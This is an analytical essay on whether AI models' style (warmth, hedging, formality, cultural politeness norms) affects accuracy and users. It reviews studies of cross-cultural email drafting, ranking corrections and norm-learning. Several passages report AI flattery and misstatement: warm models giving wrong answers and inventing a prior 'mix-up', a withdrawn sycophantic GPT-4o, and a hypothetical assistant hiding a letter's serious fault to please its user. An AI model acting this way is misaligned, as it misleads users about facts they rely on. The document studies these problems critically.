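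|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The multiplication assumes that people would rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This was reasonable in the experiment, where participants never saw the answer itself, but a user who reads the whole reply may notice something odd in a wrong one. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be wrong less often.

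A literal translation can misrepresent how sure a speaker is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an English speaker and a Japanese speaker each make 100 statements and are each sure of 50. The English speaker adds "I think" to 5 of the statements she is sure of and 25 of the others. The Japanese speaker adds the equivalent, *to omoimasu*, to 25 of the statements he is sure of and 40 of the others, because leaving it out can sound abrupt.

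| Speaker | Chance of being sure, with the hedge | Chance of being sure, without it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 out of 30, or 17% | 45 out of 70, or 64% |
| Japanese | 25 out of 65, or 38% | 25 out of 35, or 71% |

An assistant that learned its hedging from English tells the bakery owner, "I think the money could run out in month six." If she is used to English habits, she will put the chance that the assistant is sure at about 17%. A Japanese owner who reads an accurate word-for-word translation will put it at 38%. Leaving out the hedge would raise her estimate to 71%. The assistant needs a stronger Japanese hedge to convey as much doubt as the English version does. Swedish might need the opposite adjustment, because its nearest phrase to "I think" is much rarer and may therefore suggest more doubt.

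A developer sometimes has to change the style of a hedge to keep its substance the same. This also requires finding out how readers of each language react to hedges, because dictionaries don't record this.

Removing every hedge doesn't solve the problem, even in English. Rathi and colleagues point out that people rely on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, even more than on confident ones. A user who chooses a blunt style to save time may lose a warning she would have wanted.

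### Formality and fixed phrases

An assistant that uses the wrong politeness ending when saying "today is Saturday" in Japanese may cause offence, but the listener will still learn the correct day. Register therefore looks much easier to separate from factual content than warmth or hedging does.

There is little direct evidence from models. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm answers were both informal and affectionate, so their study can't show whether informality caused any of the damage. A better test would be to train four models on the same material, written formally or informally, with or without affection. Contractions alone probably wouldn't lead a model to agree that the Earth is flat. Formality could still cause problems if a model learned deference along with it. An assistant can write "Dear Madam" and still tell the reader that the money will run out, but one trained on very deferential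 letters might also learn to leave out bad news.

Many politeness formulas are similarly easy to remove. Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions for warm answers ruled out emojis and almost all greetings, so emojis and greetings didn't make the models less accurate.

Other formulas contain a small claim, which may be false. One of the warm models was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It began by apologising for "the mix-up earlier", although there had been no earlier conversation, and then named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. "Great question!" is also a judgement, and it is untrue of most questions. Yazan and colleagues' result gives some reason to worry about such openings, although the emojis or the emotional wording may have persuaded people instead.

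### Controlling for style in rankings

Anyone who compares assistants by popular vote has to decide how much of a win to put down to style. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous models, began to correct for style in 2024. It took the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts votes from the gap between two scores, and added the differences in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \beta_k\,(z_{A,k} - z_{B,k})\Big)$$

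Each *z* measures one feature of an answer, such as its length or its number of headings, and β measures how strongly that feature sways votes. The site estimates the scores *r* and the coefficients β together, then ranks the models by *r* alone. This ranking estimates how the models would do if all their answers were equally long and formatted the same way. In 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, so that a cheerful tone would no longer give a model an advantage.

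The correction is useful because otherwise a developer could rise in the rankings by making answers longer. But it assumes that style and substance have separate, additive effects on votes, which is the point in dispute. If warm answers tend to agree with voters' mistaken beliefs, the coefficient for warmth will include some of voters' preference for being agreed with. Similarly, an answer may be longer because it mentions a third fault in the business plan, in which case correcting for length could also remove credit for finding the fault.

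The formula also has a single β for each feature, as if all voters reacted to it alike. Suppose two models are equally good in substance and one is warmer. (These numbers are also invented.) For 80% of voters, warmth is worth one point in the model's favour, so they choose the warm model 73% of the time. For the other 20% it counts one point against, so they choose it 27% of the time. Overall, the warm model wins

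$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx 0.64$$

of the votes, and the formula gives warmth a coefficient of about 0.57.

For the whole pool of voters, subtracting 0.57 points from the warm model correctly produces a tie. Suppose a company applies the same correction in a country where everyone belongs to the 20%. The warm model starts one point behind because of its manner alone, so a fair correction would add a point. Subtracting 0.57 instead leaves it 1.57 points behind a model that is no better. If the voters had been evenly split, the coefficient would have been zero even though every voter cared about warmth, and an analyst might have concluded that nobody did.

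The remedy is to estimate a separate coefficient for each group of voters. That requires enough votes from each group and a sensible way to define the groups. Most of the AI judges that Ghate and colleagues tested had stylistic preferences of their own, so AI judges are not a neutral substitute for voters.

### Which elements can be settings

The evidence favours treating formality as an adjustable setting. A company can let users and local teams choose forms of address, honorifics and most politeness formulas, provided it checks that users still understand bad news. But apologies, compliments and expressions of agreement should be true, like any other claim.

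Hedges belong in the alignment target whenever they express doubt. An assistant can drop "I may be missing something" if the phrase is only polite, but not if it might actually be missing something. The wording of a hedge has to vary between languages, but it should give readers the same impression of how sure the assistant is.

Warmth is the hardest trait to classify as style or substance. The experiments show that developers can't assume a warm setting is safe just because its instructions mention only tone, but they don't show that every kind of warmth makes models less accurate. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a model can be kind about feelings and firm about facts. The risk to accuracy is a reason to include warmth in the alignment target, though not necessarily to choose one level of it for everybody. Before a company offers the bakery owner a warmer assistant, it should test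 that version's accuracy separately, including with users who are upset and users who are confidently wrong.

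## What an ill-fitting style does to users

If an assistant's style doesn't suit the bakery owner, she may be irritated, or trust the assistant more or less than she should, even when it gets every fact right. The clearest experiments concern emails and other texts that people write with an assistant's help.

### Emails to a superior

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers to imagine writing to a supervisor they had known for years. Each wrote three emails in their own language: one asking for leave at short notice to attend a friend's wedding, one objecting to a change in how the team collected data, and one turning down an extra project. They wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could press a button for a ready-made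 draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was "low-context" and the other "high-context", in Edward Hall's terms. The researchers varied the order of the drafts and rotated the topics.

The measure of style is the sum of two counts per 100 words. One counts markers of indirectness, such as hedges and understatement. The other counts markers that soften an imposition, such as apologies, thanks and polite requests. In the low-context request for leave, missing the wedding is "truly not an option for me", while the high-context one includes "I apologize for this selfish request".

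That apology leaves the boss nothing to infer, so the score measures Hall's contrast only loosely. Without AI, the Japanese workers scored higher than the Americans, mainly because they used more apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely". Their higher score is better evidence that they softened their emails than that they left more unsaid.

Compared with the same person's unaided email, emails written with the high-context draft had an average of 2.60 more markers per 100 words, and those written with the low-context draft had 2.09 fewer. These averages combine groups whose results differed greatly.

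| Writers | Draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of the final email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Low-context | −3.70 | 87% |
| Japanese | High-context | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Low-context | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | High-context | +4.90 | 94% |

### How much of the shift is arithmetic

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a culturally mismatched draft is more disruptive than a matched one. But the same pattern would appear if a mismatch had no special influence at all. Suppose a writer normally uses *b* markers per 100 words and the draft has *d*. A share *k* of the final email comes from the draft, and the writer adds the rest in their usual style. Then

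$$\text{final} = k\,d + (1-k)\,b, \qquad \text{shift} = \text{final} - b = k\,(d - b)$$

The shift is the distance between the draft and the writer's habit, multiplied by the share of the email taken from the draft. In an invented example, Japanese writers normally use 10 markers and Americans 6, the high-context draft has 10 and the low-context draft 6, and 90% of every email comes from the draft. The Japanese writers then shift by −3.6 with the low-context draft, the Americans shift by +3.6 with the high-context draft, and neither group shifts with the draft that matches its habit. Everyone in this example is equally willing to accept a draft, so the shifts differ only because some drafts are further from the writer's habit.

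The formula also predicts that each extra marker in a person's unaided email will lower the shift by *k*, which averaged about 0.91 in the experiment. The researchers' estimate was 0.93. Taken at face value, this means the style of the final email depended very little on how its sender had written before. But the close match is probably partly luck, because a single email on a different topic is a noisy measure of someone's habits, and that noise alone would push the estimate towards 1. A comparison group who wrote all three emails without AI would have shown by how much.

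The choice of drafts also made the shifts larger. For each topic, the researchers came up with three situations and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write drafts for each, from both English and Japanese prompts. They then used the situation whose highest- and lowest-scoring drafts were furthest apart. This is a sensible way to test whether a draft can change an email's style, but it means 3.70 and 4.90 are not estimates of what happens in an ordinary office.

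Every selected low-context draft came from an English prompt, and every selected high-context draft came from a Japanese prompt. A Japanese worker who prompts in Japanese would therefore often get something closer to the matched draft. The choice of model matters too. Across all 54 candidate drafts, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.08 markers when prompted in Japanese, slightly fewer than Claude averaged when prompted in English (8.65).

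Despite these allowances, Japanese and American workers do write to their bosses differently when they write alone, and people who accept a draft mostly let it set the style, even when it isn't their own. The Japanese participants took slightly less of their email from the mismatched draft than from the matched one, and the Americans showed no reliable difference. This measure doesn't count deletions, so an American could have cut half the draft's apologies and still scored 100%, but the rise of 4.90 markers shows that most of the softening stayed in.

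Many participants probably noticed when a draft's style didn't suit them. When asked afterwards which draft had felt more natural, 49% of the Japanese participants chose the high-context one and 19% the low-context one. The Americans had a weaker preference, with 30% choosing the low-context draft, 22% the high-context one, and 40% finding them equally natural. No boss was going to read the emails, so participants had little reason to fix a draft they disliked. The analysis also excluded anyone who hadn't requested both drafts, which removed 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. One American who declined the drafts wanted to write "from how I really felt". The results therefore describe people who are willing to use a draft.

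Researchers could score only the words people add to a draft to find out whether it influences them beyond the words they copy. The Japanese participants may have resisted the drafts' style. Their two AI-assisted emails differed by 3.93 markers, compared with 5.43 for the Americans, and the small difference in how much the two groups copied can't explain that gap. The Japanese participants may have added apologies to the low-context draft. But the researchers scored the Japanese emails in English translation, and the Japanese versions of the drafts may have differed less to begin with.

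### Indian and American writers

The email study extends an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure, and a festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could press a key to accept one.

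In a typical task, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. AI text made up about 53% of what the Indians wrote and 42% of what the Americans wrote. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

Emails are the best evidence on style here because they don't mention culturally specific topics such as biryani or Thanksgiving. A simple program trained to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each email was right 82.9% of the time for emails written without AI and 60% for those written with it. Since 36 of the 65 people who wrote with AI were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. Grammatical errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar doesn't explain the convergence. The Indians' vocabulary became as varied as the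 Americans', which hardly changed.

Arithmetic also explains part of this result, because texts will resemble each other if one model writes about half of each. It doesn't explain why, with suggestions, Indians moved further towards how Americans write unaided (0.22 standard deviations) than Americans moved towards how Indians write unaided (0.12). That difference fits the model's American leanings. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and Christmas for a favourite festival. But the Indians also accepted more of its text, which could contribute to the difference. Both shifts are small. The statistical test also treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the similarity results look more certain than they are.

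The Indian participants also benefited less from the suggestions. Both groups worked faster with them, but the Indian participants saved less time per accepted suggestion and more often had to change what they had accepted.

The problem doesn't seem limited to people outside the West. Everyone in that experiment wrote in English with an American company's model. In the study of Japanese and American workers, however, each group wrote in its own language, and the Americans' emails changed at least as much as the Japanese ones. If an American firm adopted an assistant with Japanese office manners, its staff would presumably start apologising for selfish requests.

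### A friendly guide and a curt one

Style can affect users even when everyone comes from one country. In Derner and colleagues' experiment with NAVI, the chatbot that gave directions to an embassy, all 470 participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. They had eight minutes to find the right building on a map. Of those guided by the friendly version, 76% succeeded, compared with 62% of those guided by the direct one. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 percentage points.

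Users' satisfaction with the conversation averaged about 102 for the friendly version and 96 for the direct one, on a scale from 19 to 133. By the formula used earlier for cultural differences, a randomly chosen user of the friendly version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the direct one about 60% of the time. Users' ratings of how natural and helpful the assistant was weren't reliably higher for the friendly version.

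Tone may not explain the whole effect, because the friendly version also repeated directions to confused users. The direct version was instructed to be "brief, curt, and to the point" and not to offer any clarification of its own. Many people who like directness would still expect a guide to notice that they were lost. A test of tone alone would need both versions to repeat directions equally often.

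Satisfaction was also a poor guide to success. Frequent chatbot users enjoyed the conversation more but found the embassy less often, and people who found it weren't reliably happier with the chat than those who didn't. A company that adjusts its assistant's style based on satisfaction scores could easily miss a change that makes users less likely to complete their task.

### What people in different countries want

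*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest experiment across countries. In it, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with versions of GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own languages, about everyday subjects such as food. Some versions had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and varying response times. Some were warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and matched the user's style. The rest had both sets of features or neither.

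Participants then played a game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The version with every humanlike feature received almost exactly as many as the plainest one. Its warmer manner made people write more but did not make them more trusting, at least in small talk about food. Yazan and colleagues found that people more often accepted a warm chatbot's wrong answers, but they tested difficult factual questions, which leave more room for error than small talk does.

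In Brazil, humanlike features made people more willing to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend, and more trusting by their own account. In Japan, all three measures fell when the chatbot had the informal presentation without the added warmth. Each version had only about 100 users in each country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

They suggest that people in Japan, who are used to humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. Register could be another reason, since an informal tone in Japanese can mean dropping the polite verb endings, which is a bigger step with a stranger than writing "Hey!" in English. The experiment can't settle this, because it combined the informal tone with emojis, a name and uneven pauses.

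Surveys have found larger differences, but in what people want from imagined systems. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about an ideal future AI for a purpose such as running a home or helping a team. On a five-point scale, the Chinese respondents rated a sense of connection with the AI 1.2 points higher than the European Americans did and human control over it about half a point lower.

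| Preferred an AI that… | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

African Americans fell between the other two groups on all three, so a single "American" setting would be wrong for many Americans. The last row is most relevant to style because it suggests a fixed manner would disappoint most of the Chinese respondents. However, nobody in the survey talked to an AI, and people who want a connection may not like the phrases a company uses to create one. For example, Chinese users made a joke of ChatGPT's promise to catch them steadily.

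What people want also depends on the task. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews earlier user studies, whose results are mixed. People rated conversations higher when the style matched how they expected an assistant to address them, but no style did best overall in a test of a working voice assistant. When people could set a chatbot's empathy themselves, they turned it up for wellbeing and down for coding, and some found the empathy padded or fake.

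A mismatch can also affect how well the assistant works. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study of prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese. Rude prompts tended to make models perform worse, and the best level of politeness varied by language. Someone whose ordinary way of asking resembles the rude prompts might therefore get poorer help. The survey also notes that there is still little evidence on how well assistants adapt to a user's own norms.

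### The objection that norms always change

Ways of speaking have always spread through contact, and most people don't regard the result as damage. English speakers, for example, took up "I think" in the eighteenth century. Some users also want a foreign style. A Japanese engineer writing to a client in Texas may be glad of a direct draft, and may have paid for lessons in writing that way. On this view, an assistant that pulls emails towards another culture's habits is only speeding up an ordinary process, and often helps people.

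Sakai and colleagues agree that change is normal, but reply that AI works on a much larger scale than contact between individuals and keeps pushing in the same direction. When two people from different countries work together, each can adjust to the other, whereas a ready-made draft doesn't adjust to its reader.

Assistants do adjust in conversation, though. *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures* (Chang and Wang, 2025) analysed 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people born in many different countries. It tested whether each side's choice of words predicted the other's later choices, and found that models adapted to users more often than users adapted to models. The conversations averaged fewer than four exchanges, which gives little evidence of who follows whom. If the finding holds, it weakens the reply for long chats, in which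 the assistant has plenty of the user's writing to follow. It weakens the reply less for the engineer who types "decline the meeting" and gets a whole email back, because the assistant has only those three words to follow.

Some people do want a foreign style, and that counts against correcting drafts by nationality. Even for an email to their own boss, about a fifth of the participants in each country preferred the draft meant to suit the other country. But this doesn't justify giving a foreign style to people who haven't asked for it. The engineer chooses directness because he knows who will read the email. The workers in the experiment were writing to a superior in their own language, and the researchers chose the style of each draft. Cameron's call-centre operators didn't choose their style either, but they at least knew it was scripted.

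### Effects nobody has measured yet

Much of the worry about using another culture's manners concerns how the recipient will react, but no supervisor read the emails in this experiment. Sakai and colleagues argue that too little softening is riskier in a Japanese office than too much is in an American one. That is plausible, but it needs a test in which real managers judge the emails. Managers who suspect that AI wrote an email might also stop reading anything into its tone, in which case it would matter little whether the email included apologies.

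No one has shown that these tools permanently change how people express themselves when they work alone. In chats lasting a few minutes, Derner and colleagues found that people didn't generally copy the assistant's style. Those who chatted with the friendly guide didn't write longer or more cheerful messages than those who had the curt one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), signs of AI disappeared from students' essays once the students wrote without it, and access to AI didn't make the essays more alike.

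Other evidence suggests that language models are changing how people speak and write. The same paper cites a finding by Yakura and colleagues that spoken language is shifting towards words that language models use especially often. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of a writer's native language have become fainter in academic English since language models arrived. Many of those writers may have used AI to polish the text, and the paper didn't test whether reading AI prose changes how people write without AI. Picking up a word such as "delve" is also a much smaller change than no longer apologising to one's boss.

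A better study would follow the same people for months and score the politeness and directness of their unaided speech and writing before and after they start using an assistant. People who haven't yet used one are getting harder to find. Only 24 of the 175 workers in the email experiment said they never used AI to write emails, so even the unaided emails came mostly from people who had already used AI for this. Emails that participants sent before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 might be the best baseline left.

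## Whose norms to aim for

A woman in Lucknow, whose first language is Hindi, is applying to manage a warehouse for a logistics firm in Pune. She pastes her application letter into an assistant and writes, in English, "Please give me a frank review of this." In the letter, she writes that she "handled a team" but doesn't say how many people were in it or what they achieved, an omission that would weaken an application almost anywhere. She also uses the first paragraph to thank the manager for his valuable time, which may be a fault or good manners.

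A company that treats style as part of the alignment target has to decide how its assistant should answer a user. The assistant could follow the norms of the language the user is writing in, follow what the user seems to want, or apply one plain standard to everyone.

### Following the language

It seems reasonable to expect an assistant to follow the manners of the language it is using, just as people who move abroad usually try to learn the manners along with the grammar. Language is the one thing an assistant can be fairly sure of when a conversation starts, so it doesn't have to guess the user's nationality. Some choices come with the language, such as whether to use casual or respectful verb endings in Japanese. Readers also tend to judge a Japanese letter by Japanese conventions, whoever wrote it.

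The simplest method is to put the norms in the prompt. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) tested this in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, using five emails that American employees had written to an imaginary boss. The emails asked for more time, turned down an evening event, disagreed with a deadline, apologised for wrong data and gave thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each one into Japanese with three prompts, and 50 native speakers rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7.

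| What the prompt contained | How the email addressed the boss | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to translate | First name with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Also who was writing to whom, and a request for a polite tone | Surname with *-san* or *-sama* | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also an outline of Japanese business etiquette | Surname with job title | 5.83 | 5.64 |

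About two thirds of the improvement in tone came from telling the model who would read the email and asking it to be polite. The further gain from the etiquette lesson was too small to distinguish from chance. The basic translations already scored well above the middle of the scale, and the longest prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap between their score and a perfect 7. The emails also stayed almost as direct, although the longest prompt included a note that Japanese business communication is often indirect. Five emails are too few to show whether GPT-4.5 generally fails to apply that advice.

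The longest prompt also changed the meaning of one email. The American writer had explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date and had asked for two more days. The Japanese version added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese boss might take this as ordinary modesty, but the writer had admitted no such failure, and a writer who can't read Japanese wouldn't know that the admission had been added.

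Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, an assistant translating a text shouldn't change anything it wasn't asked to change, though in a conversation it may point out that a change is needed. This rule is sensible for the confession but less helpful for the greeting. An American boss would find a first name normal, but a Japanese boss might find it rude, so the assistant may have to change the name to keep the greeting's effect.

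### Learning norms from native speakers

Developers can also train models to follow cultural norms, as the gains on taarof showed. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with 31,700 answers from models and people. Native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 on how well they fitted local expectations. The researchers then trained four small models to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

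After training on native judgements, the average score of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese ones. Larger sets of general preference data helped less. Mistral 7B, which started with the lowest scores, barely improved in Japanese (2.34 to 2.35). Native judgements therefore help most when a model already contains some knowledge of the culture.

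CARE covers food, proverbs and social rules far more than tone, so it is only indirect evidence about style. It also relied on only nine main raters: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers. Nine other people checked a sample of the scores, and their close agreement with the main raters suggests the scores weren't careless. But two Arab speakers can't represent everyone from Morocco to Iraq, and the speakers who wrote new questions about social norms were international students, who may notice different things from people who have never left their home country.

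The researchers had people who had spent time abroad search for posts about culture shock, because people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Models usually did better when questioned in the local language than in English, but the gap was narrower for everyday common sense. Guo and colleagues think this is because locals leave such things unsaid, while foreigners ask about them and get explanations. A model trained on a lot of Hindi text could therefore still miss rules that Hindi speakers never need to state.

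### Writing the norm down first

In *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model writes down the norms that apply to a situation, and a second model reads them before it answers. In the paper's example, someone planning a trip asks for advice about sunscreen, and the written norm leads the second model to add advice about suitable clothing. This arrangement is attractive for a developer because a reviewer can read the norm and object to it, which is much harder when the norm exists only as a tendency inside a trained model.

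The researchers trained the first model on 1,290 examples and tested the pair on a set of cultural questions called SafeWorld. The share of answers that mentioned at least one of the expected norms rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. Most of that gain didn't require training, since an untrained model in the same role reached 72.7%. Two people also checked answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them. They found an expected norm in 73% of the answers from the trained pair, and in 75% when the first model was untrained but had seen three worked examples. Writing the norm down seems to help, but there is only weak evidence that the first model needs special training.

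These scores only measure whether an answer mentions a norm, so advice to cover one's shoulders counts as a success whether or not the traveller wanted it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their system could present a country as uniform or a common practice as an obligation. They want users to be able to dispute a norm or decline advice based on it.

### Where a language is a poor guide

The training examples for NORMCRAFT came from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions, or about five for each. A model that knows five things about a country will probably bring them up too often. Guo and colleagues found the same fault in older collections, one of which stated that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish. OpenAI's Spec included a spoken example, in which a user asks about Mount Everest and then asks the assistant to continue in a Nepalese accent. The rejected reply begins "Yes,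 my friend!" and mentions brave sherpas, playing a character when the user had asked only for an accent.

The woman in Lucknow is writing in English, which is the first language of many Americans and a working language for many Indians, so it isn't clear which norms her language implies. If the assistant learned how to be polite in English mainly from American text, following the language means treating her like an American. If it switches to what it takes to be the manners of Hindi speakers because of her name, it is guessing her ethnicity rather than following the language.

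Averages are a problem even when the assistant guesses the country correctly. Suppose that the warmth people want from an assistant follows a bell curve with a spread of 1 in each of two equally large countries, and that the two averages are *d* apart. Let the mismatch be the average squared distance between the warmth people want and the warmth they get. One setting halfway between the two averages gives a mismatch of 1 + *d*²/4, while a separate setting for each country gives 1. Separate settings therefore remove this share of the mismatch:

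$$\frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{d^2}{4 + d^2}$$

Hong Kong and European American students differed in how much they valued calm, with a *d* of 0.39. For a gap of that size, separate settings remove less than 4% of the mismatch. For the largest gap in that study, a *d* of 1.08, they remove 23%. The students were rating feelings and goals rather than assistants, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. But they suggest that national settings would leave most people about as badly served as before, except where grammar or a strong shared rule leaves little variation within a country.

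### Following the user

That arithmetic is the best argument for adapting to individuals. A cue from a user's own messages removes a share *r*² of the mismatch within her country, where *r* is the correlation between the cue and what she wants. A weak cue with a correlation of 0.2 removes 4%, as much as the national setting removed for calm, while a cue with a correlation of 0.5 removes 25%. An explicit request such as "Please be frank" is presumably a stronger cue than most.

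*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of variation within countries. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person read 20 everyday requests and chose the best of four answers to each. Three of the answers differed in their values. For example, an answer to "I'm struggling with a loss" might draw on religious faith, or avoid religion and say that healing takes time.

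The researchers placed each participant on two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four corners. The researchers then placed 21 language models on the same scales. Nearly all of the models' answers in English fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, which included only 41% of the people.

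The study measured the values in an answer, not its politeness or warmth, but it still counts against a national default for style. People who disagree this much about what to say to the bereaved are unlikely to all agree about how to say it. Zhang and colleagues also found that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so the woman in Lucknow might get different advice about the same letter if she switched languages. Anthropic found a similar dependence on language in Claude and has left open how much of it is desirable.

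### When custom and preference conflict

An assistant that follows an individual's preferences needs a rule for when they conflict with what the people around her expect. For example, someone who values honesty might ask whether to correct a coworker in public, in a country where people prefer indirect feedback. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built a large set of these conflicts and made models choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

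Of the six main models, Llama and GPT-5.4 mini were the most willing to allow the preference, while Mistral almost always chose the custom. Mistral usually did so even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore the custom, which is hard to defend as respect for anyone.

The country in the scenario affected the models' choices much more than age or gender did. On average, the models allowed personal preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones. They also gave people less freedom in their own country than abroad. If the same pattern holds for advice about job applications, models would give less weight to the woman's request for frankness because she is an Indian writing to an Indian firm, and would follow the same preference more often for an American. Nobody has yet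 shown that this happens, because the scenarios mostly concern matters such as dining and visiting rather than feedback.

The researchers also questioned 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do themselves and what they thought was socially appropriate. They agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety among their compatriots and judge foreigners by simpler rules. A company that asked Americans how Indians like to receive criticism might therefore get more consistent but less accurate answers than if it asked Indians.

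Models' uncertainty was a poor guide to which cases people found difficult. Its highest correlation with participants' uncertainty was only 0.24. Giving models a participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help, since it brought some models closer to people's choices and moved others further away. The study was mainly in English and offered only two choices in each case, whereas a human adviser would often suggest a compromise, such as correcting the coworker privately after the meeting.

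### Profiling and flattery

One of OpenAI's examples shows how a demographic profile fails. A user wearing traditional dress on a video call asks for dinner recipes. The rejected answer begins "Based on your outfit" and suggests dishes from the culture the assistant infers. OpenAI calls this "presumptuous and potentially offensive". The approved answer asks which cuisines or ingredients the user prefers.

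A guess about manners is harder for the user to notice. An assistant that says "based on your outfit" has revealed its reasoning, and the user can reply that she wants a pizza. If it softens its criticism because her name looks Indian, she sees only a kind review and doesn't know there is a guess to object to. Tenzer and colleagues propose cultural profiles that users can see and select, such as "Japanese workplace". These profiles still simplify a culture, but the user chooses which one to use and can turn it off.

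The other danger comes from accurate cues. Suppose the assistant notices over several months that the woman replies cheerfully to praise and stops writing after criticism. It could correctly conclude that she likes praise and not mention the missing facts about her team. Following her signals this closely would make her less likely to get the job. A written rule isn't enough to prevent this. As *SpecEval* (2025) points out, OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew.

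A company can reduce the risk by limiting what the signals may change. They could affect the order of points, the amount of encouragement and the formality, but never whether the review mentions a serious fault. This is similar to OpenAI's rule for whole countries, which lets tone vary but not facts. Explicit requests should also count for more than inferred tastes. If she asks for a frank review, she should get one even if she has tended to like praise in the past.

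### One plain standard

Someone who distrusts both kinds of guessing may prefer an assistant that uses the same plain, courteous manner with everyone, as a competent foreign doctor might, and doesn't try to pass as a local or a friend. People often forgive a stranger for missing a custom, but may be less forgiving of one who imitates them badly. A single standard is also easier to publish and test, and users everywhere can learn what the assistant's phrases mean.

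The assistant's fixed rules would cover the cases where style affects honesty. It would state any serious problem in words the user can't miss, and its apologies, praise and hedges would have to be true.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, provide some evidence that users would accept such a manner. They measured how human an answer sounds by having an older language model, GPT-2, estimate how likely the text *s* is to follow "He said" or "She said", compared with "It said":

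$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

On this measure of how human a text sounds, "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. The researchers applied it to more than 400,000 examples from five preference datasets. People made the choices in four of them and an AI model in the fifth. In each dataset, the preferred answers sounded slightly less human than the rejected ones. The largest difference was 4%, in PRISM, whose 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. Greetings were a possible exception, since people seemed to prefer "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query", but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no reliable differences by race, gender or age.

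The preferred answers often differed from the rejected ones in more than tone. In one pair, a user asks how old the assistant is, and the rejected answer is "i am 30 years old", while the preferred one explains that it is an AI. In another, the user asks a programming question, and the rejected answer opens with "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one goes straight to the solution. A person could choose the better answer in both cases without disliking human-sounding language. The measure also covers only the first 300 characters, where pleasantries tend to appear.

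A more direct test gave a weaker result. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human, and people compared its answers with the original's on 500 requests. They preferred the new version for 40% and the original for 36%, a difference that chance could explain. This still gives some support to the plain manner, because people didn't seem to miss the friendliness much. Some found the plainer answers clearer and shorter. One disliked an AI implying that it was sorry, since it can't feel things. Others preferred the original because it was friendly and engaging.

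### Why a plain manner belongs to someone

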